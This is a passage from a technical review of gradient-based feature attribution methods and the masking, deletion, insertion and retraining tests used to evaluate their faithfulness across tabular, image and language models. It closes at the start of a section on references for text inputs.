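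It did far better on the unsigned tests. Its keep-absolute score was 92% of the way from random's score to EG's with independent features, and 78% with correlated features. Its weakest unsigned result was 0.616, on the remove-absolute test with imputed values and correlated features, where EG scored 0.880 and random scored 0.275.

EG beat IG on 17 of the 18 tests with correlated features, and matched or beat it on all 18 with independent ones. EG's scores were only 1% to 5% higher on the signed tests, and its largest relative lead on any test was 7%. Such small margins are unsurprising for data with a linear label, because EG and IG give the same attributions for a linear model if IG's reference is the average input.

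Erion and colleagues report that EG's lead is statistically significant, with p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin, so it depends only on how many of the 18 tests EG won, not by how much. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, although they share a dataset and many differ only in the replacement value.

### Hiding patches in vision transformers

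Covert and colleagues compared the vanilla gradient with IG in 2022, using vision transformers that they had fine-tuned to cope with hidden patches, so the tests needed no replacement value for those patches. The images came from ImageNette, which has ten of ImageNet's classes; MURA, which has X-rays of bones and joints labelled normal or abnormal; and Pets, which has 37 classes. Each score is the average predicted probability of the correct class.

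| Images | Test | Vanilla gradient | IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.808 | 0.930 | 0.951 |
| MURA | Deletion | 0.537 | 0.796 | 0.847 |
| Pets | Deletion | 0.519 | 0.802 | 0.845 |
| ImageNette | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
| MURA | Insertion | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.849 |
| Pets | Insertion | 0.876 | 0.899 | 0.848 |

The vanilla gradient did clearly better than integrated gradients (IG) on deletion, where IG was only slightly better than a random order. On insertion, the two were about equal on MURA, and IG did better on Pets and on ImageNette, where the vanilla gradient was no better than random.

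The team repeated the ImageNette tests with a tiny, a small and a large transformer, and with one trained on masked images from the start. In all four cases, the vanilla gradient had the better deletion score and IG had the better insertion score, though the size of the effect varied. On the large transformer, the deletion scores were 0.905 for the vanilla gradient, 0.948 for IG and 0.956 for a random order. The vanilla gradient's insertion score on that model was 0.911, well below the 0.957 for a random order.

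Part of the gap on deletion may come from how the team combined the entries for each patch into one number. They added up absolute values for the vanilla gradient but kept the signs for IG, so IG's positive and negative entries could cancel. Keeping the signs makes sense for IG because the sum is then the patch's net contribution, but the comparison therefore varied the pooling as well as the attribution method. The team also used 10 points per line for IG, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

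Covert and colleagues did test another choice, whether to compute the attributions for pixels or for the patches' embeddings. IG's deletion score on ImageNette was 0.930 either way. This is expected because the embedding is a linear function of the pixels, so the signed sum over a patch is the same. The vanilla gradient scored 0.860 with pixels and 0.808 with embeddings, the version in the table. SmoothGrad scored 0.779 with pixels, better than either version of the vanilla gradient, but 0.942 with embeddings, barely better than random. This choice changed SmoothGrad's score by more than the difference between the vanilla gradient and IG.

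IG's weak deletion score on ImageNette is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because even a method that measures the effect of removal directly did not score much better. That method, leave-one-out, blanks out one patch at a time and records how far the probability falls, and it scored 0.917.

### Explaining classes the image doesn't belong to

The vanilla gradient lost its advantage on deletion when Covert and colleagues used the methods to explain the probability the model gave to wrong classes. Deleting the patches that support a wrong class should lower that class's probability. On ImageNette, the average probability of the wrong classes was 0.005 when they deleted patches in random order, 0.004 when they used IG's ranking and 0.020 when they used the vanilla gradient's.

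The same thing happened with X-rays that the model had classified as normal. When the team explained the "abnormal" class, the deletion scores were 0.151 for IG, 0.170 for random and 0.197 for the vanilla gradient. Covert and colleagues observed that most methods produce explanations that look alike across classes. If a map highlights the object for every class, the test deletes the object first, which makes the other classes more likely.

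The faithfulness correlation, which compares summed attributions with changes in the output, shows the same reversal. For the correct class on ImageNette, it was 0.703 for the vanilla gradient and 0.403 for IG. For the wrong classes, it was −0.682 for the vanilla gradient and 0.294 for IG.

The vanilla gradient's 0.703 is probably not evidence of a good ranking. SmoothGrad also scored 0.703, despite a deletion score close to random. Because the test pools sets of all sizes, set size alone could produce a high correlation when no attribution is negative. Set size could also produce the negative correlation for the wrong classes, whose probabilities tend to rise as the test hides more patches.

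### Replacing pixels in convolutional networks

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found the opposite pattern on convolutional networks. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and three networks: an ordinary ResNet-18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its parameters as probability distributions. They replaced 5% of the pixels at a time, up to 45%, with the average value of each colour channel and recorded each network's accuracy. The table shows where the vanilla gradient and IG ranked among six attribution methods. EvalAttAI is the team's own test.

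| Test | Method | ResNet-18 | Noise-trained ResNet-18 | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Vanilla gradient | 5th | 6th | 2nd |
| Deletion | IG | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Insertion | Vanilla gradient | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Insertion | IG | 6th | 6th | 5th |
| EvalAttAI | Vanilla gradient | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| EvalAttAI | IG | 4th | 5th | 5th |

Integrated gradients was among the best methods on deletion but among the worst on insertion. The vanilla gradient ranked well on insertion, but only Grad-CAM did significantly better than a random order on that test. Grad-CAM was also the only method that did worse than random on deletion. Nielsen and colleagues took these contradictions as a sign that deletion and insertion may not measure faithfulness reliably.

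EvalAttAI doesn't remove anything. It repeatedly adds a scaled copy of the attribution to the image:

x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1 · a

Here x_0 is the original image and a is the attribution. Each step changes every pixel in proportion to its attribution, and the test measures how quickly the network's accuracy falls. The comparison is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Unlike ordinary masking, this test uses no replacement value and does not remove features from the image one by one. It also uses the sizes of the attributions, not just their order, and it concerns sensitivity, as the vanilla gradient does. Nielsen and colleagues expected the vanilla gradient to do well for a similar reason, namely that it uses the trained model unmodified.

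The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad were the only methods that consistently beat random noise, both on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of small medical images. Integrated gradients did not do well against the noise, even though it had the best deletion score on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Nielsen and colleagues recommend the vanilla gradient as the primary attribution method. Their results support this for questions about small changes to the input, but not about missing features.

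### Retraining the network

IG has mostly done poorly in tests that retrain the network. Hooker and colleagues, who introduced ROAR, found that raw gradients and IG identified important pixels no better than a random ranking. Combining attributions from many noisy copies of the image helped only when the method discarded their signs. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared attributions, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both beat the random ranking, but plain averaging did not.

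IG also did badly in later experiments on CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of pixel removal, training three networks for each combination, 120 in all. IG did not do well at finding the pixels that contribute most. The paper notes that IG satisfies axioms such as completeness and concludes that axioms can't replace benchmarks. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), pixels were removed in order, starting with those IG ranked highest, and the retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% were gone. DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly.

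These scores may partly reflect how smooth the maps are. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR persistently favours blurry attributions, and that ROAD, which needs less computation because it skips retraining, does too. In the 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10, for example, Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, slightly outperformed that paper's own method, InputIBA. When the team smoothed InputIBA's maps, the two methods performed similarly. IG's maps are usually speckled, so a bias towards smooth maps would put it at a disadvantage.

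*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that IG and gradient × input often score low on ROAR and ROAD, with examples from satellite images and climate data. Occlusion generally scores high in the same examples. The survey also warns that some methods look faithful when the test removes the most important features first and unfaithful when it removes the least important first.

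### Integrated and expected gradients on photographs

In 2026, *FRInGe* compared IG, EG and SmoothGrad with its own variant of IG on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using six standard networks. The test ranks pixels by their largest absolute attribution across the three colour channels and replaces them with pixels from a blurred copy. It rescales the class probability so that the blurred copy scores 0 and the original scores 1.

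| Network | Insertion: IG | Insertion: EG | Insertion: SmoothGrad | Deletion: IG | Deletion: EG | Deletion: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.690 | 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.206 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.398 | 0.477 | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.481 | 0.482 | 0.582 | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.144 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.646 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.187 |
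| ResNet-152 | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.682 | 0.324 | 0.296 | 0.215 |
| VGG-19 | 0.450 | 0.423 | 0.522 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.113 |

EG had a lower (better) deletion score than IG on all six networks, but by at most 0.028. EG had the better insertion score on three networks, and IG on the other three. The 95% intervals for IG and EG overlap in all these comparisons.

*FRInGe* also uses Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which checks whether the share of the attribution that the test has restored or removed tracks the model's confidence. In the insertion version, IG scored higher than EG on all six networks, and the intervals did not overlap for Inception v3 and VGG-19. In the deletion version, IG did better on four networks and EG on two, again by small margins.

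The benchmark may understate how well EG can perform, because it used eight references per image with 16 points on each line. Spreading the same 128 gradients over 128 references would probably have given a more accurate estimate.

SmoothGrad beat both IG and EG on insertion and deletion for every network, by more than chance would explain. The benchmark doesn't include the vanilla gradient, and SmoothGrad is the most similar method in it. Features are ranked by the absolute values of their attributions, so correct signs don't improve the scores of IG and EG.

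Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image, did better still, scoring 0.758 for insertion and 0.174 for deletion on Inception v3. *FRInGe* suggests that this is partly because Blur IG's path resembles the blurred images in the test.

### Which findings repeat

The vanilla gradient has done poorly at identifying the sign of a feature's effect. It did about as badly as random when Erion and colleagues tested which features raised the output on synthetic tables, and worse than random when Covert and colleagues deleted the evidence for a wrong class in vision transformers. IG handled signs much better in both tests. This is a good reason to prefer IG or EG for finding which features count for or against a prediction.

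EG and IG also perform similarly on synthetic data and photographs. Gevaert and colleagues found a similar result for two related methods. DeepSHAP, which averages the attributions of the older method DeepLIFT over several references, didn't necessarily outperform DeepLIFT. Tests by Kim and colleagues showed that changing IG's single reference can make a larger difference than switching to EG.

Whether IG or the vanilla gradient is better at finding important features for the predicted class depends on the set-up. In Covert and colleagues' tests on transformers, the vanilla gradient did better than IG on deletion but worse on insertion. In Nielsen and colleagues' tests on convolutional networks, the results were mostly the reverse. The studies also used different images and pooled the attributions differently, and one hid whole patches while the other recoloured single pixels. We can't tell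 from their results alone which of these differences caused the reversal.

The replacement value is one plausible cause, since Picard and colleagues found that it can change the ranking of methods. IG beat SmoothGrad on deletion for all three CIFAR-10 networks when pixels were replaced with average-coloured ones, but SmoothGrad beat IG for all six ImageNet networks when pixels were blurred. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats its evaluation with several kinds of perturbation for this reason.

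Results also depend on what the test removes. *From What to How* (2025) applied deletion and insertion to internal components of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, by setting their activations to zero. Gradient-based methods did best overall, and IG generally led when the test deleted many components. IG did poorly in ROAR, which removes pixels, but ROAR also retrains the model and the CLIP experiment didn't.

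In 2022, Gevaert and colleagues ran one of the broadest image benchmarks, testing 14 attribution methods, including all three discussed here, on eight datasets with three replacement values. They found that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another, and recommended running a benchmark for each use case. Such a benchmark should pool the attributions and treat their signs in the same way for every method, or report both versions. It should also include a random ranking, because IG's deletion score of 0.930 on ImageNette, for example, is hard to interpret without the random ranking's score of 0.951.

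## Why gradient methods can score well on masking tests

A masking test changes features by large amounts, while the vanilla gradient describes only infinitesimal changes. Yet in some of the tests above, ranking features by the gradient did far better than ranking them at random. Several explanations are possible, and more than one can hold for the same model.

### When the model is nearly linear

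Suppose a test replaces feature i, whose value is x_i, with b_i and leaves the other features alone. If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the drop in output:

f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by b_i) = (x_i − b_i)·g_i − ½·(x_i − b_i)²·h_i

Here g_i is the derivative at the input, and h_i is the second derivative with respect to x_i at some point between b_i and x_i. The first term is the drop if the slope stayed constant, and the second corrects for the function's curvature. If the curvature is small, the derivative predicts the result of masking, with no need to run the model on the masked input. When b_i is 0, the first term is gradient × input.

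The formula for replacing a whole set S of features is similar:

f(x) − f(x with S replaced) = Σ_{i in S} (x_i − b_i)·g_i − ½ · Σ_{i,j in S} (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j)·h_ij

The numbers h_ij are second derivatives at a point on the line between the two inputs. The terms with different i and j come from interactions, and their number grows with the square of the number of features removed, so the later steps of a deletion test can be much harder to predict than the first.

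In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3 at the input (2, 1, 3), the first-order prediction of how f changes when features are set to zero is sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong.

| Features set to zero | Predicted drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 |
| x2 and x3 | 6 | 3 |

The prediction for x1 fails because of saturation, and the prediction for x2 and x3 together fails because they interact. Smaller steps reduce both errors. If x2 and x3 move only halfway to zero, the predicted drop is 3 and the actual drop is 2.25, so the error shrinks from 3 to 0.75. Moving x1 halfway, from 2 to 1, leaves the output unchanged, as its zero derivative predicts.

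In a linear model the second derivatives are zero, so the gradient exactly predicts the effect of masking. Ancona and colleagues show that gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG) with a zero reference and occlusion then give identical attributions. Each method multiplies x_i by a derivative. Gradient × input takes the derivative at the input, IG averages it as all the features move together from zero to their input values, and occlusion in effect averages it as only feature i moves. A linear model has the same derivative everywhere, so all three give w_i·x_i, which is how much the output drops when the test sets feature i to zero.

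Some trained networks are nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to judge the sentiment of film reviews, in which each word contributed to the output independently of its context. All the methods they tested agreed, and predicted the effect of removing words almost perfectly for nearly every number of words removed. But on Inception v3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the effect of removing input features. Near-linearity can therefore explain good scores on simple models, but probably only part of a good score on a deep image network.

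It also doesn't fully cover the vanilla gradient, which leaves out the factor x_i − b_i. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so it ranks the second investment higher. But removing the first investment would lower the predicted $115,000 by $105,000, while removing the second would lower it by only $10,000. The vanilla gradient gives the right order for masking if all the features change by similar amounts, but can give the wrong one otherwise.

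### When the test ignores signs

Leaving out the factor distorts the signs of the attributions more than their sizes. An example is a linear model with four features and a test that replaces each removed feature with its mean.

| Feature | Weight | Deviation from mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The gradient is the column of weights. Its signed values rank feature 1 as the most helpful, although feature 1 lowers the output more than any other feature, so deleting it first raises the output by 3. Measured from the output at the mean, the four deletion outputs in the gradient's order add up to −0.8. A random order averages −2.85, and the best order gives −10.9. Lower is better on this test, so the signed gradient does worse than chance.

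The gradient does reasonably well when signs are ignored. Its top two features, 1 and 2, account for 4 of the 6.1 units of total absolute contribution, or 66%. The best possible pair, features 1 and 3, accounts for 82%, and a random pair accounts for 50% on average.

Gradient methods can score well on masking tests because the size of a feature's contribution is |w_i| times |x_i − b_i|, and the gradient supplies the first factor. If the deviations x_i − b_i are unrelated to the weights, features with larger weights will have larger contributions on average. If the logarithms of the two factors also vary equally, the logarithm of |w_i| has a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of the contribution's size. The sign of a contribution is also the product of the signs of w_i and x_i − b_i, but knowing the sign of w_i doesn't help predict it if x_i − b_i is equally likely to be positive or negative.

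This explanation matches the vanilla gradient's poor signed scores and better unsigned scores on Erion and colleagues' synthetic tabular data. It probably applies almost exactly to that data, because the label was linear in the features, but it is a conjecture for deep image networks.

Signs may also matter less than they seem to in tests that track the probability of the predicted class. If that probability is 0.95, it can rise by at most 0.05 but fall by 0.95. Masking by an unsigned ranking removes some features that were lowering the probability, but the ceiling limits how much this can hurt the score. When a class has a probability near zero, the probability can hardly fall but has room to rise, so removing those features can hurt the score much more. This would help explain why the vanilla gradient lost its advantage when Covert and colleagues used it to explain classes the image didn't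 belong to, though the explanation is inferred from the range of a probability, not measured.

### When the attribution and the test share a reference

IG multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between a feature's value and its value in the reference input, a factor that the vanilla gradient leaves out. This gives IG an advantage when the masking test replaces features with their reference values.

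Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models. Let c_i = w_i·x_i, and suppose the test sets the features to zero in the order u_1, u_2, ..., u_d. The deletion outputs add up to

d·f(x) − [d·c_{u_1} + (d − 1)·c_{u_2} + ... + 1·c_{u_d}]

The first feature removed is missing at every step, so its contribution is subtracted d times, while the last feature's contribution is subtracted only once. By the rearrangement inequality, the total is lowest when features are removed in decreasing order of contribution. Gradient × input, occlusion and IG with a zero reference all rank the features by c_i, so they all get the best possible score. The same order is also best for insertion.

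Picard and colleagues then consider a test that adds random noise to a pixel instead of replacing it. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so perturbing pixel i changes the output by ½·w_i on average, whatever the pixel's value. The best order now depends only on the weights. They conclude that the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, but their sign is wrong for the noise they specify. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the smallest weight, the reverse of the vanilla gradient's order.

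The vanilla gradient's order is optimal if the noise darkens every pixel by the same amount on average. If the noise averages zero, the expected output of a linear model doesn't change, so every order scores the same. But the average squared change from perturbing one pixel is w_i² times the variance of the noise, so a test that measures the size of the change favours the absolute gradient.

Their broader point still holds after the correction. Even for a linear model, the choice of perturbation determines which attribution scores better. In the investment example, the first investment is more important if the perturbation sets an investment to zero. The second is more important if the perturbation removes $100, because the loss is then $1,000 for the second investment and $105 for the first.

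A mismatch between the reference and the replacement value can lower IG's score in the same way. Suppose two pixels have weights 1 and 2 and values 0.9 and 0.5. With a black reference, IG gives them 0.9 and 1.0 and ranks the second pixel first. If the test replaces pixels with mid-grey, coded as 0.5, masking the second pixel doesn't change the output, while masking the first lowers it by 0.4. IG with a mid-grey reference would have ranked them correctly.

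No comparable proof exists for deep networks, where the effect of a replacement value on later layers is hard to predict. But when Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with their 11 replacement values, the deletion ranking changed so much that a researcher could favour a method by choosing a suitable value. The deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer.

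Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet-50, but perhaps only because about 80% of the insertion score comes from strongly out-of-distribution images. Picard and colleagues argue that the test mostly rewards methods that return the input to something like the training images in the fewest steps. If so, the stability would reflect how the network responds to out-of-distribution images rather than how well the attributions describe its normal behaviour.

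A study of six attribution methods proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent measure. Picard and colleagues later tested this difference with 12 methods and 10 replacements, and found that the rankings still depended on the replacement. They suspect that the earlier study left out the replacements that remove the most information.

### Each method approximates a different neighbourhood

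*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a more general explanation of why the best-scoring method changes. It shows that eight attribution methods, including the vanilla gradient and IG, each fit a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs make up the neighbourhood and in how they measure the fit.

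The gradient methods fit a linear model by matching its slopes to the network's. The linear model's slopes are the same everywhere while the network's vary, so the best fit minimises the average squared difference between them over the neighbourhood. The slopes that achieve this are the average of the network's gradients over that neighbourhood. Each choice of neighbourhood gives a familiar method.

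| Method | Altered inputs in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise |
| Vanilla gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| IG with a zero reference | The input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | The same, with a number very close to 1 |
| Occlusion | The input with one random feature set to zero |

For IG and gradient × input, the linear model takes the scaling factors as its inputs, which is why both methods multiply by x_i. Occlusion fits the outputs instead of the slopes.

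Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error that the best linear model makes over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. This is because the explanation is a linear model, so its error is at least d at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. For a linear network d is 0, so the theorem doesn't imply any error. For other networks it rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, but it doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters in practice or that a masking test would ever use inputs from it.

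Their experiments are more directly relevant to masking tests. In one, they trained a network with three hidden layers to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, such as economic and health indicators. For 100 predictions, they altered the features each method ranked lowest and measured the absolute change in the prediction, which should be small if the ranking is good. When they set the features to zero, IG, gradient × input, occlusion and two other methods based on removing features did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The pattern held when they altered the top features instead, and for other networks and a dataset of credit applications. The linear calculation above predicts this pattern for a test that measures the size of the change.

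Han and colleagues recommend the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad for continuous data because these methods return the weights of a linear model. Ancona and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation usually want each feature's contribution, which requires multiplying by the input. The investor in the earlier example can use both, the weights to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to see where the present total came from. A masking test that replaces features with zero checks for contributions, so a low score on it is a poor reason to reject the vanilla gradient as a measure of sensitivity.

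### When masking disrupts the model

The explanations so far leave aside the out-of-distribution objection, that the output may fall only because the altered pixels disturb the model.

Small effects can add up quickly when an input has many features. If each of the 150,528 entries of a colour image had a derivative of size 0.001, changing every entry by 0.01 in the direction of its derivative would raise the score by about 1.5, yet the change would be invisible. Adversarial examples exploit this. Masking doesn't follow the signs of the derivatives, so much of the effect cancels, but it makes far larger changes. The model reacts most strongly to small changes in pixels with large derivatives, so masking those pixels may be especially likely to disrupt its prediction. A gradient ranking could therefore do well on deletion because it finds the pixels where the model is easily disrupted.

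A comparison by Gupta and colleagues fits this idea. They tested gradient × input and SmoothGrad on a ResNet-18 against masks learned with and without a penalty that makes them smoother.

| Test | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Learned mask, smoothed | Learned mask, unsmoothed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Insertion into a blurred image (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
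| Insertion into a grey image | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The gradient methods had the best deletion scores but did much worse than the other methods on insertion. Removing the pixels they found ruined the prediction, but restoring those pixels did much less to support it. Even a random mask had a deletion score of 0.13, as good as the smoothed learned mask and better than the unsmoothed one. Replacing pixels apparently lowers the network's confidence almost wherever they are, which is why Gupta and colleagues consider the deletion test uninformative in most cases.

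Redundant evidence could produce a similar pattern. If a photograph shows two dogs, restoring either one may be enough for the model to predict "dog", while deleting one leaves the other. A mask that covers a single dog would then do well on insertion and badly on deletion, without any disruption. The low score for random masks is harder to explain by redundancy.

The evidence is mixed on whether disruption fully explains the gradient's advantage. If it did, the advantage should disappear once the model has learned to handle masked inputs. When Hooker and colleagues retrained networks on the altered images, raw gradients did no better than a random ranking, which fits this explanation, although a retrained network can also learn to rely on other pixels. But Covert and colleagues had fine-tuned their vision transformers to handle hidden patches, and the vanilla gradient still had a much better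 deletion score than a random order, which disruption can't easily explain.

Nielsen and colleagues also blame disruption for the contradictory rankings they got from the deletion and insertion tests. Replacing a pixel creates a sharp contrast with its surroundings, a kind of contrast the network never saw in training. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad did best on EvalAttAI, the researchers' alternative test, which replaces no pixels.

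The test adds ε times an attribution a to the input, which for small ε changes the output by about ε·Σ a_i·g_i, where g is the gradient. Among attributions of the same length, the one that points in the direction of g produces the largest change, so the vanilla gradient is close to optimal on this test by construction. This confirms that the gradient measures sensitivity, but it doesn't help explain why the gradient sometimes does well on tests that remove features.

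### How training changes what gradients predict

How well a gradient predicts the effect of masking depends on the model as well as the attribution method. Training can affect this, for example by making the model ignore input changes that never occur in real data.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) make the common assumption that realistic images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. One can split a small change to such an image into a part along the surface, which leads to another realistic image, and a part that leads away from the surface. They call a model off-manifold robust if the part leading away affects the output much less than the whole change does.

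They prove that, for very small random noise, this is equivalent to the gradient lying almost along the surface. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change in output is σ²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The part of the noise that leads away from the surface contributes σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points away from it. The ratio of the two is

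‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

Suppose images have only two pixels, and realistic images differ only in the first. If the gradient is (3, 4), the second pixel accounts for 16/25, or 0.64, of the squared gradient length, so most of the model's response to noise comes from unrealistic changes. If the gradient is (3, 0.5), that share is about 0.03.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the best possible classifier has gradients that highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the class, and not, for example, an unrelated background. They hypothesize that ordinary robust training has the same effect, and support this with experiments on networks trained with noise, with penalties on gradient size, or with adversarial examples. In these experiments, the more robust a network was to unrealistic changes, the more its gradients resembled those of a generative model of the images.

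Robust training may also improve masking scores, because a robust network should react less to the artificial look of a masked image, so more of the change in its output should come from lost evidence. The proof does not establish this, since it covers only vanishingly small noise and masking takes a large step. Extending it to masking would require assumptions about how sharply the surface curves.

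Nielsen and colleagues found that neither their noise-trained network nor their Bayesian network scored consistently better on EvalAttAI than the ordinary one across attribution methods. The exception was the Bayesian network combined with the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad. They warn that robust networks tend to produce maps that look more plausible without necessarily being more faithful.

Training on masked inputs addresses the problem more directly. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model whose original training already included a special mask token. In each batch, they left half of the examples intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. They also tested statistically whether masked text produced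 unusual internal activations in the model, and it almost never did.

They then masked the highest-ranked tokens, recomputed the attributions, masked the next group, and continued until every token was masked. The score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method, as a percentage. A negative score means the method did worse than random masking. The table gives results for sentences labelled by sentiment (SST2) and for a synthetic reasoning task (bAbI-2).

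| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| IG, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |

With unsigned scores, the vanilla gradient and IG performed almost equally. With signed scores, IG did much better, while gradient × input did worse, falling below random on the sentiment task. So the vanilla gradient was good at finding tokens that mattered to this model, and IG also showed which way they pushed the prediction. Masking one token at a time was the best of these methods on sentiment and matched signed IG on the reasoning task, as expected for a model that has learned to handle masks.

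Madsen and colleagues believe that the fine-tuning made the gradient methods more faithful. They compared their results with earlier ones from a test that retrained the model after every round of masking, expressing each area as a percentage of the theoretical best for an unsigned ranking. The vanilla gradient's figure rose from 26.1% to 40.4% on the sentiment task and from 57.8% to 96.3% on the reasoning task. The cause of this improvement is still a conjecture, because the model and the test both changed, and retraining can leak the correct label through the mask. Madsen and colleagues did not measure the same methods on a normally fine-tuned model, because masking would be out-of-distribution for it and the scores would be invalid.

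### What a good score is evidence for

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that help clarify what a masking score can establish. *Agreement* requires the attribution to predict the effect of each input change to within a chosen tolerance. *Validity* requires the changes to be of a kind that appeared in the model's training or that the model was explicitly regularised to handle. The paper argues that gradients can substitute for removing features only if the model is nearly linear over the whole step or robust to off-manifold changes, and that standard training guarantees neither.

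Training a model on masked inputs makes masking a valid test, but it does not ensure that the gradient agrees with the test's result. Suppose the model in the running example had learned during training that a zero means "missing". Setting x1 to zero would then be a valid test, but the gradient would still predict no change when the output falls by 1.

How well a method agrees with a masking test also depends on which features the test removes. Gradient × input gives (0, 3, 3) and IG gives (1, 1.5, 1.5). If the test removes only x2, the output drops by 3. Gradient × input predicts this exactly, and IG predicts half of it. If the test removes x2 and x3 together, the output still drops by 3, but now IG is exactly right and gradient × input predicts 6.

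Attributions don't have to match the effects of masking to get a good deletion score, because the score uses only the order of the features. A good score shows that this order predicts how the model responds to one kind of replacement better than a random order does. It is evidence about missing information only if the model can handle the masked inputs. It doesn't show that the attributions have the right sizes, and it is weak evidence about their signs unless the test includes features that lower the output or classes that the model rejected.

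Running the same feature ranking through two tests can narrow down why it scores well. If the ranking does well when the test adds noise but poorly when the test replaces features, it probably reflects sensitivity. If it does well on deletion but poorly on insertion, as the gradient methods did for Gupta and colleagues, disruption and redundant evidence are both possible explanations. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned to accept masked inputs can help separate them.

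## Attribution in language models: tokens and internal components

A language model's input is text, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The model looks up an embedding for each token, and this lookup has no useful derivative. Gradient methods therefore take derivatives with respect to the embeddings, which often have thousands of entries each, and then combine each token's derivatives into one score, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*.

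### One score per token

The gradient for a token is a vector with as many entries as the token's embedding. Two common ways to reduce it to one number are to take its norm (length) or its dot product with the embedding. The table applies both to three made-up tokens with two-entry embeddings.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.5, 3) | 3.04 | −2 |
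| B | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 |

The norm of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding is the fastest rate at which the output can change as that embedding moves. It is never negative, so it can't show that token A lowers the output and token B raises it. Token C has the largest norm, although the steepest direction from its embedding may not lead towards any real word.

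The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is gradient × input, summed over the embedding's dimensions. It keeps the sign, but it measures only how the output responds to small changes in the embedding's length. If a model used only an embedding's direction, the dot product would be zero for every token, even the important ones. Many language models rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer uses them, but they also carry the unscaled vector forward, so its length still has some effect.

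For integrated gradients (IG), adding up the entries for each token preserves completeness and the sign, which a norm would discard. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use this sum in *GRAINS*, a method for steering models away from undesirable answers. They explain the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a dispreferred one. On a test of truthfulness with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially strengthened the preference for the better answer, while removing those with the most positive scores weakened it.

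### References for missing words

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, and each common reference has a drawback.

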